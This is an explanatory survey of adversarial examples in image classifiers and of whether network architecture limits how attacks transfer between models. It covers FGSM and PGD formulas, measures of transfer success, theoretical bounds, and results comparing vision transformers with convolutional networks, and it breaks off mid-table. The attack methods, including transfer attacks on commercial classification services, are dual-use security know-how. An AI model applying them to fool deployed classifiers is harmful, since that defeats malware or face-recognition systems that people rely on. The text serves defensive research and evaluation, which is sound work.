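# Can Neural Network Architecture Reduce the Transfer of Adversarial Attacks?

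## What it means for an adversarial attack to transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. The altered picture looks the same as the original to a person, but the network gives it a different label. An adversarial example computed against one network also tends to fool other networks, including ones the attacker has never had access to. This is called transfer, and it makes adversarial examples a practical security problem because someone who wants to get past a malware filter or a face-recognition service can work out the attack on a model of their own.

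Several proposed defenses against transfer involve architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that a designer fixes before training sets the network's weights. A designer can choose an unusual architecture, split a network into parallel branches, combine several networks that err on different inputs, or deploy many variants of one model. Whether any of these defenses helps depends a good deal on what counts as a successful transfer and which attacker the defense is meant to stop.

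### Computing the change

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. Given a natural input x with true label y, a changed input x′ is adversarial if the model gives it a label other than y and its distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. What the budget allows depends on the distance measure, or norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single value in the image may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, the limit applies to all the changes together. Digital images store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels.

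To find x′, attackers use the same machinery that trains the network. Training relies on a loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and on gradients, which give the direction and rate at which L changes when something else changes. In training, that something else is the weights. The attacker holds the weights still and takes the gradient with respect to the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

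x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

FGSM moves each value in the image by the full budget, ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Suppose three values in an image are 128, 51 and 204, the loss changes by +0.000009, −0.000001 and +0.000002 for each level of brightness added to them, and ε is eight levels. FGSM changes them to 136, 43 and 212, which adds only about 0.0001 to the loss. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the slopes across all of them average four millionths in size, as these three do, the total rise is 8 × 150,528 × 0.000004, or about 4.8. With the standard cross-entropy loss, that would take the network's confidence in the right label from 90% to below 1% if the loss rose in a straight line. Random noise of the same size does very little, because its effects on the loss mostly cancel.

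The loss does not climb in a straight line, of course. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. With steps of two levels, the value that began at 51 goes to 49. If the slope has turned positive there, the next step raises the value again. FGSM would have moved it straight to 43 and perhaps lowered the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that an attacker using only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD.

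### What the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one particular wrong answer. The difference is large on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes that include many breeds of dog, because an untargeted attack succeeds if the model mistakes a German shepherd for a Doberman.

A white-box attacker has the architecture and weights of the target model and can run PGD on it directly. A black-box attacker does not have the weights, and must either query the model and use its outputs or rely on transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a pure transfer attack as one in which the attacker has full access to a surrogate model, computes the adversarial examples on it, and sends the target no queries while doing so.

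The defence with the best record is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right label for the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues write it as a game between two optimisers:

min over weights θ of the average of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, here PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. The resulting model's robust accuracy is its accuracy under a stated attack and budget. This figure is always an upper bound, since a better attack may lower it. This is why Carlini and colleagues emphasise adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. They call evaluation against attacks that ignore the defence "of very limited utility".

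Evaluations without adaptive attacks usually go wrong because of gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker but does not remove the adversarial examples. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports a clear case in an ImageNet network that Kurakin and others had earlier trained on one-step adversarial examples. A one-step attack computed on the network itself, with a budget of 16/256, caused errors on 26.6% of 10,000 test images. The same attack computed on four other networks and transferred to this one caused errors on 35.2% to 36.3%, although transferred attacks should not be stronger than an attack computed on the network itself. Training had made the loss curve sharply around each image, so the gradient at the image did not point in a useful direction. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient was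 enough to escape the sharply curved region.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences with claimed white-box robustness, all from a single year of a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on some form of gradient masking, and attacks built for those seven broke six completely and one partially.

### How researchers found transfer

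In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and reported that they transfer between networks. To test whether the perturbations were specific to one training run, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half and a third network on the other, then searched for the smallest changes that would make the first network misclassify every test digit. The second network misclassified 26.2% of the altered digits, and the third misclassified 5.9%. When they enlarged the same perturbations from a typical size of 0.06 to 0.1, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of the larger size caused error rates under 3%.

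Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast attack a year later. They proposed that attacks transfer because networks behave almost linearly and those trained on the same task learn similar directions. They also found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed that transfer is not limited to neural networks and also occurs between logistic regression, support vector machines and decision trees. They then uploaded MNIST to the machine-learning platforms of Amazon and Google, which each trained a classifier by undisclosed methods, and used 800 queries to label training data for their own surrogate. Adversarial digits from the surrogate, with a large ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, fooled Amazon's classifier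 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. The queries make this a mixture of transfer and query attack, though 800 is not many.

### Counting successes

Amazon's classifier had an accuracy of 92.17% on clean digits, so it already misclassified nearly 8% of them before the attack. The 96.19% includes any of those errors that remained. This hardly affects the result here but matters a lot in other experiments, and Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input must have been classified correctly.

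Suppose we test how well an attack transfers from a surrogate model to a target model on 10,000 images. The target classifies 8,000 of the clean images correctly and misclassifies the other 2,000 both before and after the attack. The surrogate also classifies 7,500 of those 8,000 correctly. The attack fools the surrogate on 6,000 of the 7,500, and 3,000 of those 6,000 also fool the target. The attack fools the target on another 400 of the 8,000, which the surrogate either still classified correctly under attack or had misclassified before it.

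| What one counts | Images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Target wrong after the attack, out of all images | 5,400 of 10,000 | 54% |
| Target wrong after the attack, out of those it had right | 3,400 of 8,000 | 42.5% |
| Both models right before and both fooled, out of all images | 3,000 of 10,000 | 30% |
| Both models right before and both fooled, out of those where both were right and the surrogate was fooled | 3,000 of 6,000 | 50% |

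The same attack on the same target has four success rates between 30% and 54%, depending on how success is measured. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between targets. Suppose a second target classifies 9,500 of 10,000 clean images correctly, and the attack fools it on 4,600 of those. Its error over all images is 51%, so it looks safer than the first target, whose error is 54%. But among the images each target classified correctly, the attack fools the second target on 48.4% and the first on 42.5%, so the second looks less safe.

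*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses the base in the table's second row, the images the target classified correctly, so that existing errors are not counted as successful attacks. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines transfer as in the bottom row, because a rate over all images also depends on the accuracy of both models and the strength of the attack on the surrogate. But leaving out the attack's strength also hides how much damage it does. If a weak attack fooled the surrogate on only 2,000 images and half of them transferred, the bottom row would still read 50%, while the share of all images lost to transfer would fall from 30% to 10%. The bottom row is therefore a good measure of how far two models share weaknesses, but not of danger. The second row is more useful to a defender, provided clean accuracy is reported with it, because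 a defence that misclassifies the most fragile images even without an attack removes them from the base and so gets a better score.

The choice of attack matters as much as the base. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. The iterated version of FGSM, which is PGD without the random start, fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of them, against 49.2% for plain FGSM. On VGG-16, an older design, plain FGSM did better, with 54.6% against 36.5% for the iterated attack. An attack can fit its surrogate so closely that it works less well on other models, so a defence that stops transferred PGD may still fail against other transferred attacks. The same benchmark includes an adversarially trained model on which the two attacks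 score 39.7% and 40.0%. The benchmark's success rate counts every misclassified image, so most of that 40% may well be mistakes the model makes without any attack.

A large budget can also mislead. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, point out that an untargeted attack at 16/255 may succeed because the distortion damages the picture for every model, not because the models share a weakness. They prefer 4/255, or targeted attacks at 16/255, and count only images that every system under comparison classified correctly before the attack. They also divide the transfer success rate by the white-box success rate on the same target. If a transferred attack fools a robust model on 30% of images and a white-box attack fools it on 40%, the ratio is 0.75. An ordinary model with rates of 60% and 100% has a lower ratio, 0.6, although the transferred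 attack fools it on twice as many images.

### Three questions about one system

Say that a developer has built a system out of several parts, either an ensemble, whose members are complete networks with combined outputs, or a single network with parallel branches. "Does it reduce transfer?" can then mean any of three things:

- (a) Does an attack computed on one member or branch fool the others?
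- (b) Does an attack computed on an outside surrogate fool the whole system?
- (c) Does the whole system withstand an adaptive white-box attack?

Much of the work on diverse architectures measures (a), since it is the easiest to measure and the most natural to train for. But a good result on (a) doesn't guarantee one on (b) or (c). Suppose the input has two values and the system has two members, one whose loss depends only on the first value and one whose loss depends only on the second. An FGSM attack on either member doesn't affect the other, so the result on (a) is perfect. An attacker who knows both members changes both values by ε. An ℓ∞ budget allows the full change to each value, so each member is damaged as much as by an attack made for it alone, and (c) fails completely. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker has to split the change, but each member still takes about 71% of the damage.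 The system can fail on (b) too, because an attack on any outside surrogate that uses both values will produce the same two-value change, even if the attacker doesn't know that the system has separate members.

Low transfer between members is not enough to make a system robust, and it is not necessary either. An ensemble of identical copies of one adversarially trained network does as badly as possible on (a), because any input that fools one copy fools them all, but it is exactly as robust under (b) and (c) as the single network.

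Real ensembles without special training tend to fail at (a). Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve networks and 87.9% when it targeted only one. Papernot and colleagues tried a vote among five very different kinds of model, and adversarial examples computed on just one of them made the vote wrong 44.14% of the time.

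The answer to (b) depends on which surrogate the attacker picks. Mądry and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using an adversarially trained network and an ℓ∞ budget of eight pixel levels. The network's accuracy on clean images was 87.3%. Seven-step PGD reduced it to 86.0% when the attack was computed on a copy of the network trained only on ordinary images, and to 64.2% when it was computed on a copy trained adversarially from a different starting point. PGD run on the network itself reduced accuracy to 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with 20. Testing only with the ordinary copy would therefore make the network seem almost immune to transferred attacks.

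Researchers have usually tested transfer with ordinary surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares an attacker who must use an undefended surrogate with one who may also choose a defended one. The second attacker's expected damage to accuracy is 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues had already recommended testing with a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data, and also with a strong adversarially trained one.

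In principle, a good answer to (c) does carry over to (b), because an insider can do anything an outsider can. In practice, this holds only if the white-box attack is competent, and the network that Tramèr and colleagues examined shows how it can fall short. Comparing the two attacks is therefore also a check on the white-box one. If a transferred attack beats the white-box attack on the same system and budget, the white-box figure is too optimistic and a better attack is needed.

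Question (a) matters in itself only when the parts are separate deployments. For example, if each customer's device runs a different variant of a model, an attacker can take one device apart and build attacks against its variant. The risk to the other customers then depends on whether those attacks transfer to their variants.

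## Why attacks computed on one network fool another

An attacker with a surrogate model perturbs an input to raise the surrogate's loss, hoping to raise the target's loss too. When this works is easiest to see with linear classifiers, because their gradients are the same at every input.

### Two linear classifiers

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks a class by the sign of the total. The score is this total, with its sign set so that it is positive when the classifier picks the right class. The score is also the margin, the amount it must fall before the answer changes. Its gradient with respect to the input is the list of weights, up to sign.

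Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best attack on the surrogate is a step of length ε directly against its gradient. The same step lowers the target's score by

ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the norm, or length, of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The cosine is the gradient alignment. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the step makes the target more confident in the right answer.

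Suppose ε is 1 and the target has a margin of 0.5 and a gradient of norm 1. With an alignment of 0.8, the score falls by 0.8 to −0.3, so the attack transfers. With an alignment of 0.3, the score falls only to 0.2, and the target still classifies the input correctly. But if the target's gradient has norm 2 with the same margin, the score falls by 0.6 to −0.1, and the attack transfers despite the poor alignment.

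The margin divided by the norm is the distance from the input to the target's decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. That distance is 0.5 in the first two cases and 0.25 in the last. The attack transfers when ε × cos θ is larger than the distance. At a distance of 0.5, an attacker who has the target's weights needs a step of length 0.5. An attacker with a surrogate needs a step of 0.625 if the alignment is 0.8, and 1.67 if it is 0.3. Poor alignment means the attack needs a larger step, but doesn't rule it out.

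Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every value by ε, so transfer depends on how often the surrogate's and target's gradients agree in sign. In the earlier FGSM example, the attack on the colour image raised the network's own loss by 4.8. If a surrogate's gradient matches the target's in sign for 60% of the values, and the target's slopes are all about the same size, the attack raises the target's loss by a fifth as much (60% − 40% = 20%), or 0.96. This still lowers the target's confidence in the right label from 90% to about 34%.

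The alignment between different networks' gradients is surprising because two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d. This is 0.036 for a 784-pixel MNIST digit and 0.0026 for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values. If two ImageNet classifiers had unrelated gradients, a transferred attack would need a step nearly 400 times as long as a white-box attack.

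### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Deep networks are not linear, but over a small enough change their loss is close to a straight line. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use this approximation to extend the calculation to any model with gradients. Let ĝ be the surrogate's loss gradient and g the target's. A transferred ℓ2 attack then raises the target's loss by about

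ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ ≤ ε ‖g‖

The right-hand side is what a white-box attacker achieves, so the alignment is the fraction of the white-box damage that survives transfer. They derive three quantities from this:

- S is the norm of the target's loss gradient with respect to the input, which limits the damage of any attack, whatever the surrogate.
- R is the gradient alignment between surrogate and target.
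- V is the variability of the surrogate's loss landscape. It is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given input when one retrains the surrogate on different samples of the same kind of data. If V is high, the point that the attack finds may be a quirk of one surrogate's training run, with nothing like it in the target.

To test these, Demontis and colleagues trained models to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for each target and a separate 5,900 for each surrogate. The models were support vector machines, logistic and ridge regression, random forests, and small neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. They trained a simple and a complex version of each kind. The simple version had stronger regularisation, a penalty or limit that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely.

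Within each type of model that could be attacked using gradients, the simpler version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Simpler versions were also better surrogates on average, even with a fifth of the surrogate data. Alignment predicted how much of the white-box error a transferred attack would reproduce.

S can only be compared between models of the same kind. The complex logistic regression, for example, had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model. The two linear classifiers suggest that this is because vulnerability depends on the margin divided by the gradient's norm, rather than on the norm alone.

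Random forests have no gradients, but attacks computed on other models fooled them on the digits even with small budgets. One tree checked whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack changed the result by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random forests held up much better on Android malware, where the attacker could add at most 30 features to an app. Changing so few features is unlikely to affect every tree. A model's structure can therefore matter a great deal, but how much depends on the changes the attacker is allowed to make.

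None of this explains why gradients align. A defender can't measure the alignment in advance, because it depends on which surrogate the attacker chooses.

### Why dissimilar gradients are not enough

Training two networks to have gradients at right angles on every training image may not stop attacks from transferring, because a gradient only describes the slope at one point and the attacker moves away from that point. Suppose the target's margin is 0.5 and its gradient is at right angles to the attacker's step. If the slope along the step starts at 0 and steepens downward by 2 for each unit of distance, the margin will have fallen by 1 after a step of length 1, and the target will misclassify the image.

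*TRS* (2021), which is mainly about a method for training ensembles, illustrates the same problem with two decision boundaries that almost coincide. Each boundary is like a very fine staircase, and the stairs are offset so that one boundary is horizontal wherever the other is vertical. The two gradients are at right angles almost everywhere, but any perturbation longer than a stair crosses both boundaries.

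A network is β-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance between inputs. Over a step of length ε, curvature can then add at most βε²/2 to the change in loss predicted by the gradient at the starting point. *TRS* uses this limit to derive upper and lower bounds on transfer. The bounds apply to targeted attacks under an ℓ2 budget, and they measure transfer as the share of all inputs that both networks classify correctly before the attack and give the attacker's label afterwards.

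The upper bound is

Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε² ]

F is the surrogate and G the target, and ξ_F and ξ_G are their average losses on clean inputs. ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either network assigns to the attacker's label on a clean input, B is the largest gradient norm of either network, and S_max is the highest gradient alignment on any input. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. A single step can't follow two gradients that point in different directions, and the step that has the largest effect on the less affected network bisects the angle between them. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive.

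As an invented example of how the terms interact, suppose the two average losses add up to 0.1, ℓ_min is 4, B is 2 and ε is 0.5.

| Smoothness β | Gradients never align (S_max = 0) | Gradients align fully somewhere (S_max = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 4.9% | at most 5.7% |
| 7 | at most 18% | at most 40% |
| 10 | no bound | no bound |

At β = 10, the bound gives no guarantee against transfer, even if the two networks' gradients are orthogonal everywhere. At β = 1, gradient alignment hardly affects the bound. The right-hand column includes the case where surrogate and target are the same network, so the 5.7% limit also applies to white-box attacks. The smooth networks in the top row therefore resist transfer mostly because they are hard to fool even with a white-box attack.

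The lower bound is

Pr(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)] / (c_G + ε) − [ε(1 − α) / (c_G + ε)] · √(2 − 2S_min)

where α is the attack's failure rate on the surrogate, η_F and η_G are the two networks' error rates on clean inputs, and S_min is the lowest alignment on any input. To get c_F and c_G, one takes the lowest loss that a network gives any label after the attack, subtracts the loss that it gave the attacker's label before, and divides by the gradient norm. For c_F one adds βε²/2 before dividing and takes the largest value over all inputs. For c_G one subtracts it and takes the smallest. With everything else fixed, the bound has the form C − k√(1 − S_min), so the guaranteed transfer rises with alignment.

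Both bounds are loose. If F and G are the same network, every successful attack transfers, but the lower bound is zero or less because c_F is at least as large as c_G. The upper bound uses the worst case over all inputs, so a single image on which the two networks' gradients point in the same direction sets S_max to 1. If the inputs include images that belong to the attacker's class, ℓ_min is close to 0 and the upper bound doesn't apply. The theorems are more useful for identifying the quantities that affect transfer than for predicting a transfer rate.

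An experiment in the same paper supports the point about smoothness. An MNIST ensemble trained only to keep its members' gradients dissimilar was 66.2% accurate against white-box FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, but 0.0% accurate against 50-step PGD. Adding a smoothness penalty raised accuracy against PGD to 93.0%. But the penalty also shrinks each member's gradients, so some of that gain would probably have come without any reduction in transfer.

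### Features that come from the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, suggest why gradients align. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. Other useful features are non-robust. One example might be a faint texture that happens to be more common in photographs of cats. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will learn from such a texture as readily as from ears.

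To show that networks can learn from features people don't notice, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" gave each CIFAR-10 training image a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify it as a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks completely mislabelled, with every dog labelled a cat, for example. Yet new networks trained on it classified 43.7% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figure was 64.4%. Because the visible features all pointed to the wrong answer, the networks must have learned useful features from the perturbations.

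If networks trained on the same kind of data learn the same non-robust features, an attack that reverses those features in one network will reverse them in another. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on relabelled images whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. ResNet-50's attacks transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from those images. Of these explanations, this one comes closest to linking architecture and transfer, although it rests on five data points. It doesn't explain why one architecture learns ResNet-50's features more readily than another.

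Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use these features from "adversarial bugs", which come from blind spots in one particular set of weights. The bugs should transfer badly, which may partly explain why iterated attacks sometimes transfer worse than plain FGSM.

### How much two models share

An attacker may not even need a surrogate. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) took the average MNIST 3 and the average 7 and shifted each test digit along the line between them, towards the other class. The shift had an ℓ2 size of 4, and the right labels were still obvious to a person. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network, which scans the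 image with small filters. The attack was computed without any model, so some of what looks like transfer between networks must come from the data they share. The convolutional network's smaller drop suggests that architecture affects how vulnerable a network is to such attacks.

The same paper measures how many independent directions an attacker can use. Suppose a full step along the gradient raises the loss five times as much as is needed to fool the model. A step of the same length then needs a cosine of only 1/5 with the gradient, and up to 25 such steps can be at right angles to one another. In general, the maximum is 1/α² for a cosine of α, rounded down and limited by the number of input values. The larger the set of working directions in each of two models, the more likely the sets are to overlap.

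Tramèr and colleagues searched for these directions on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 5, a generous limit equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. For two fully connected networks of different depth, an average of 44.28 directions per digit fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. A random mixture of the surrogate's directions fooled the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, 15.18 directions fooled the surrogate and only 2.24 of these transferred, though random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

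In the direction of an attack, the measured distance from an input to an undefended network's decision boundary averaged 1.64, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. That gap grew to 0.63 when the second network had undergone adversarial training. An attack of size 5 goes well past both boundaries.

These numbers measure how much two models share but don't explain why. The paper shows that sharing isn't inevitable. Over 60% of attacks normally transfer between linear and quadratic classifiers of 3s and 7s. The researchers altered two central pixels of every image so that their signs matched in 7s and differed in 3s. A linear model can't use this pattern, because neither pixel is informative on its own, but a quadratic model multiplies pixels together, and the product of these two identifies the digit perfectly. Both models were still easy to fool, but attacks on one stopped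 working on the other. To fool both, the attacker had to add the two perturbations together.

### Whether similar networks share attacks

Two networks can have very different weights and still compute much the same thing. Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks with the same convolutional architecture on MNIST, using a penalty to push their weights various distances apart. The distance had no relation to how often attacks transferred. In a late layer, one network's values were almost a linear function of the other's. If the last layers of both networks use the same information in different coordinates, a perturbation that corrupts it in one network will corrupt it in the other.

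They then penalised this linear relationship during training. In their illustration, which reduces each network's features to one dimension, a linear function of one network's features explained 0.991 of the variation in the other's without the penalty and 0.605 with it. Attacks transferred considerably less often, though the improvement shrank as the attack budget grew. Accuracy on clean digits rose from 94.5% to 95.4% for convolutional networks and fell from 98.2% to 96.2% for fully connected ones. They also applied the idea within a single network by giving it two decorrelated bottlenecks.

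Wiedeman and Wang deliberately changed the correlation between the networks' features and saw transfer fall, which is better evidence of a cause than an association across existing networks would be. But they tested only pairs of classifiers with the same architecture, on MNIST, so the result doesn't show whether networks with different architectures learn linearly related features on harder images.

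In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) measured the similarity of 20 standard convolutional networks of different designs. They used Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA), which measures whether images that produce similar activations in a layer of one network also do so in a layer of another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. Using four measures of correlation, they found no consistent link between similarity and transfer. The two most similar networks, SqueezeNet and MNASNet, had one of the lowest transfer rates.

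A decision tree that used the similarity scores and layer counts predicted transfer to within one percentage point in 96% of cases for targeted black-box attacks, and in 91% for a targeted attack that searches for the smallest change. But the success of these attacks varied by only about 3 points between networks, so close predictions were easy. For white-box attacks as a group, the tree came within one point in about 3% of cases and did worse than always guessing the average.

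The success rates look doubtful. Most of the transferred attacks succeeded over 90% of the time, but attacks on the networks they were computed for succeeded only 87% of the time on average. The count may include errors that the attacks didn't cause. Even if the rates are right, CKA may be the wrong measure, because it compares how two networks respond to differences between images, while attacks depend on how they respond to tiny changes in a single image.

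Klause and Bunzel found that small networks such as AlexNet were better surrogates and that large networks were easier targets. This fits the results of Demontis and colleagues on simple and complex models, although a network's size isn't the same as the strength of its regularisation.

### What a different architecture would have to change

The attacker can reduce the variability of the surrogate's loss by training a simple, stable surrogate or several of them. The defender can only increase the distance between inputs and the target's decision boundary or reduce the target's alignment with the surrogates attackers are likely to use.

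A greater distance from an input to the decision boundary helps against every attacker, including one who has the network's weights. An architecture that made the loss smoother and its gradients smaller relative to the margin would reduce transfer by increasing this distance, but only because it made the network more robust. Adversarial training aims for that robustness directly.

To reduce alignment, an architecture would have to make the network use different features of the data and keep the gradients apart across the whole perturbation budget, as well as at the original image. Rearranging layers isn't enough if training still finds the same features. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so either the architecture would have to make the usual non-robust features hard to compute, or an extra training term would have to discourage them. Giving up these features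 would probably reduce accuracy, because they carry a lot of information. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 images perturbed towards random classes, where almost nothing but non-robust features could help, still reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary test images.

If two branches of a system learn different features, attacks on one may well fail to fool the other, as with the altered 3s and 7s. But if the branches simply use separate parts of the input, Tramèr and colleagues expect attacks computed on a model that uses the whole input to fool both, as in the earlier example of a two-member system. To resist attacks computed on outside surrogates, the whole system therefore has to avoid the features that ordinary networks learn, and a training method that only compares the branches with each other does not encourage this.

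## How far attacks carry between networks of different architecture

Developers usually choose an architecture for its accuracy and train it without considering other people's networks. If different architectures naturally learned different features, attacks built on one would mostly fail on another, and defenders would get some protection without extra effort. Since 2016, researchers have tested attacks built on one ordinary ImageNet network against others, with success rates from 0% to nearly 100%. Architecture explains only part of that range, since the type of attack, the training data and the training settings usually vary too and can matter as much.

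### Convolutional networks, 2016 to 2018

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) made the first large study of transfer on ImageNet. They used five convolutional networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and chose 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, so that no existing error could count as a successful attack. Their untargeted attack ran for 100 steps and changed brightness values by a root mean square of about 23 levels, compared with at most 8 for an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

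These attacks fooled networks other than the surrogate on 61% to 95% of the images. They did not transfer better between networks of the same family. An attack computed on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 on 77% of images, and one computed on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on 78%.

Targeted attacks rarely transferred. They always produced the chosen label on their own surrogate, but other networks gave that label to at most 4% of the images. Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial classification service whose model and training data they did not know. They judged that Clarifai gave an irrelevant label to 57% of the targeted images computed on VGG-16, but a label close to the target to only 2%.

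They also measured gradient alignment and found cosines close to 0 between every pair of networks. Yet when they moved an example image along VGG-16's gradient, all five networks stopped recognising it at roughly the same distance. The attacks changed the images enough to succeed despite poor alignment, and a cosine close to 0 may still be well above chance.

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran attacks between all 306 pairs of 18 ImageNet networks from seven families and found that transfer depended on the family. With the iterated version of FGSM, transfer was close to 100% between ResNets of different depths, among DenseNets and among VGG networks. Transfer to other families was often much lower, even when the attacker could change every value by 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 76 levels, a distortion anyone would notice.

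The VGG networks were an exception in that attacks computed on them transferred well to all the others. Su and colleagues suggest this is because later designs build on VGG's plain stack of convolutions. Transfer also depended on direction, with attacks transferring easily from VGG-16 to Inception-v2 but poorly the other way. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports the same two patterns. Iterated attacks between VGG-13 and VGG-16 succeeded over 90% of the time, nearly twice as often as attacks from any other architecture.

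The choice of attack probably explains part of the disagreement about architecture families. Su and colleagues found that plain FGSM transferred best, that iterated FGSM transferred worse the more steps it took, and that attacks designed to find the smallest possible change transferred worst. The more closely an attack fits its surrogate, the more it should matter whether the target has a similar architecture. Their rates also count every image the target gets wrong, even those it would misclassify without an attack. One target, a tiny MobileNet, classifies only 41.5% of clean ImageNet images correctly, so it looks easy to fool whatever the surrogate.

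These results are dated because they came before vision transformers, now the main alternative to convolutional networks, and before most attacks designed specifically to transfer.

### Transformers against convolutional networks

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and uses self-attention to exchange information between all of them. A convolutional network starts with small neighbourhoods of pixels and gradually combines them. If changing the architecture alone could make a network learn different features, the effect should appear in a comparison of these two designs.

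Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested eight CIFAR-10 networks: four vision transformers (ViT), two Big Transfer networks (BiT) and two conventional ResNets. The BiT networks are convolutional but, like the transformers, are pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger dataset than the usual ImageNet. For each pair of surrogate and target, they took 1,000 images that both networks classified correctly and ran FGSM, PGD and PGD with momentum, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. They kept the highest of the three success rates. When the surrogate and target had the same architecture, they trained a separate copy as the surrogate.

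The largest network in each group gives the pattern:

| Surrogate | Target ViT-L-16 | Target BiT-101x3 | Target ResNet-164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | 89.6% | 44.7% | 14.8% |
| BiT-101x3 | 13.7% | 100.0% | 9.3% |
| ResNet-164 | 5.0% | 11.2% | 85.7% |

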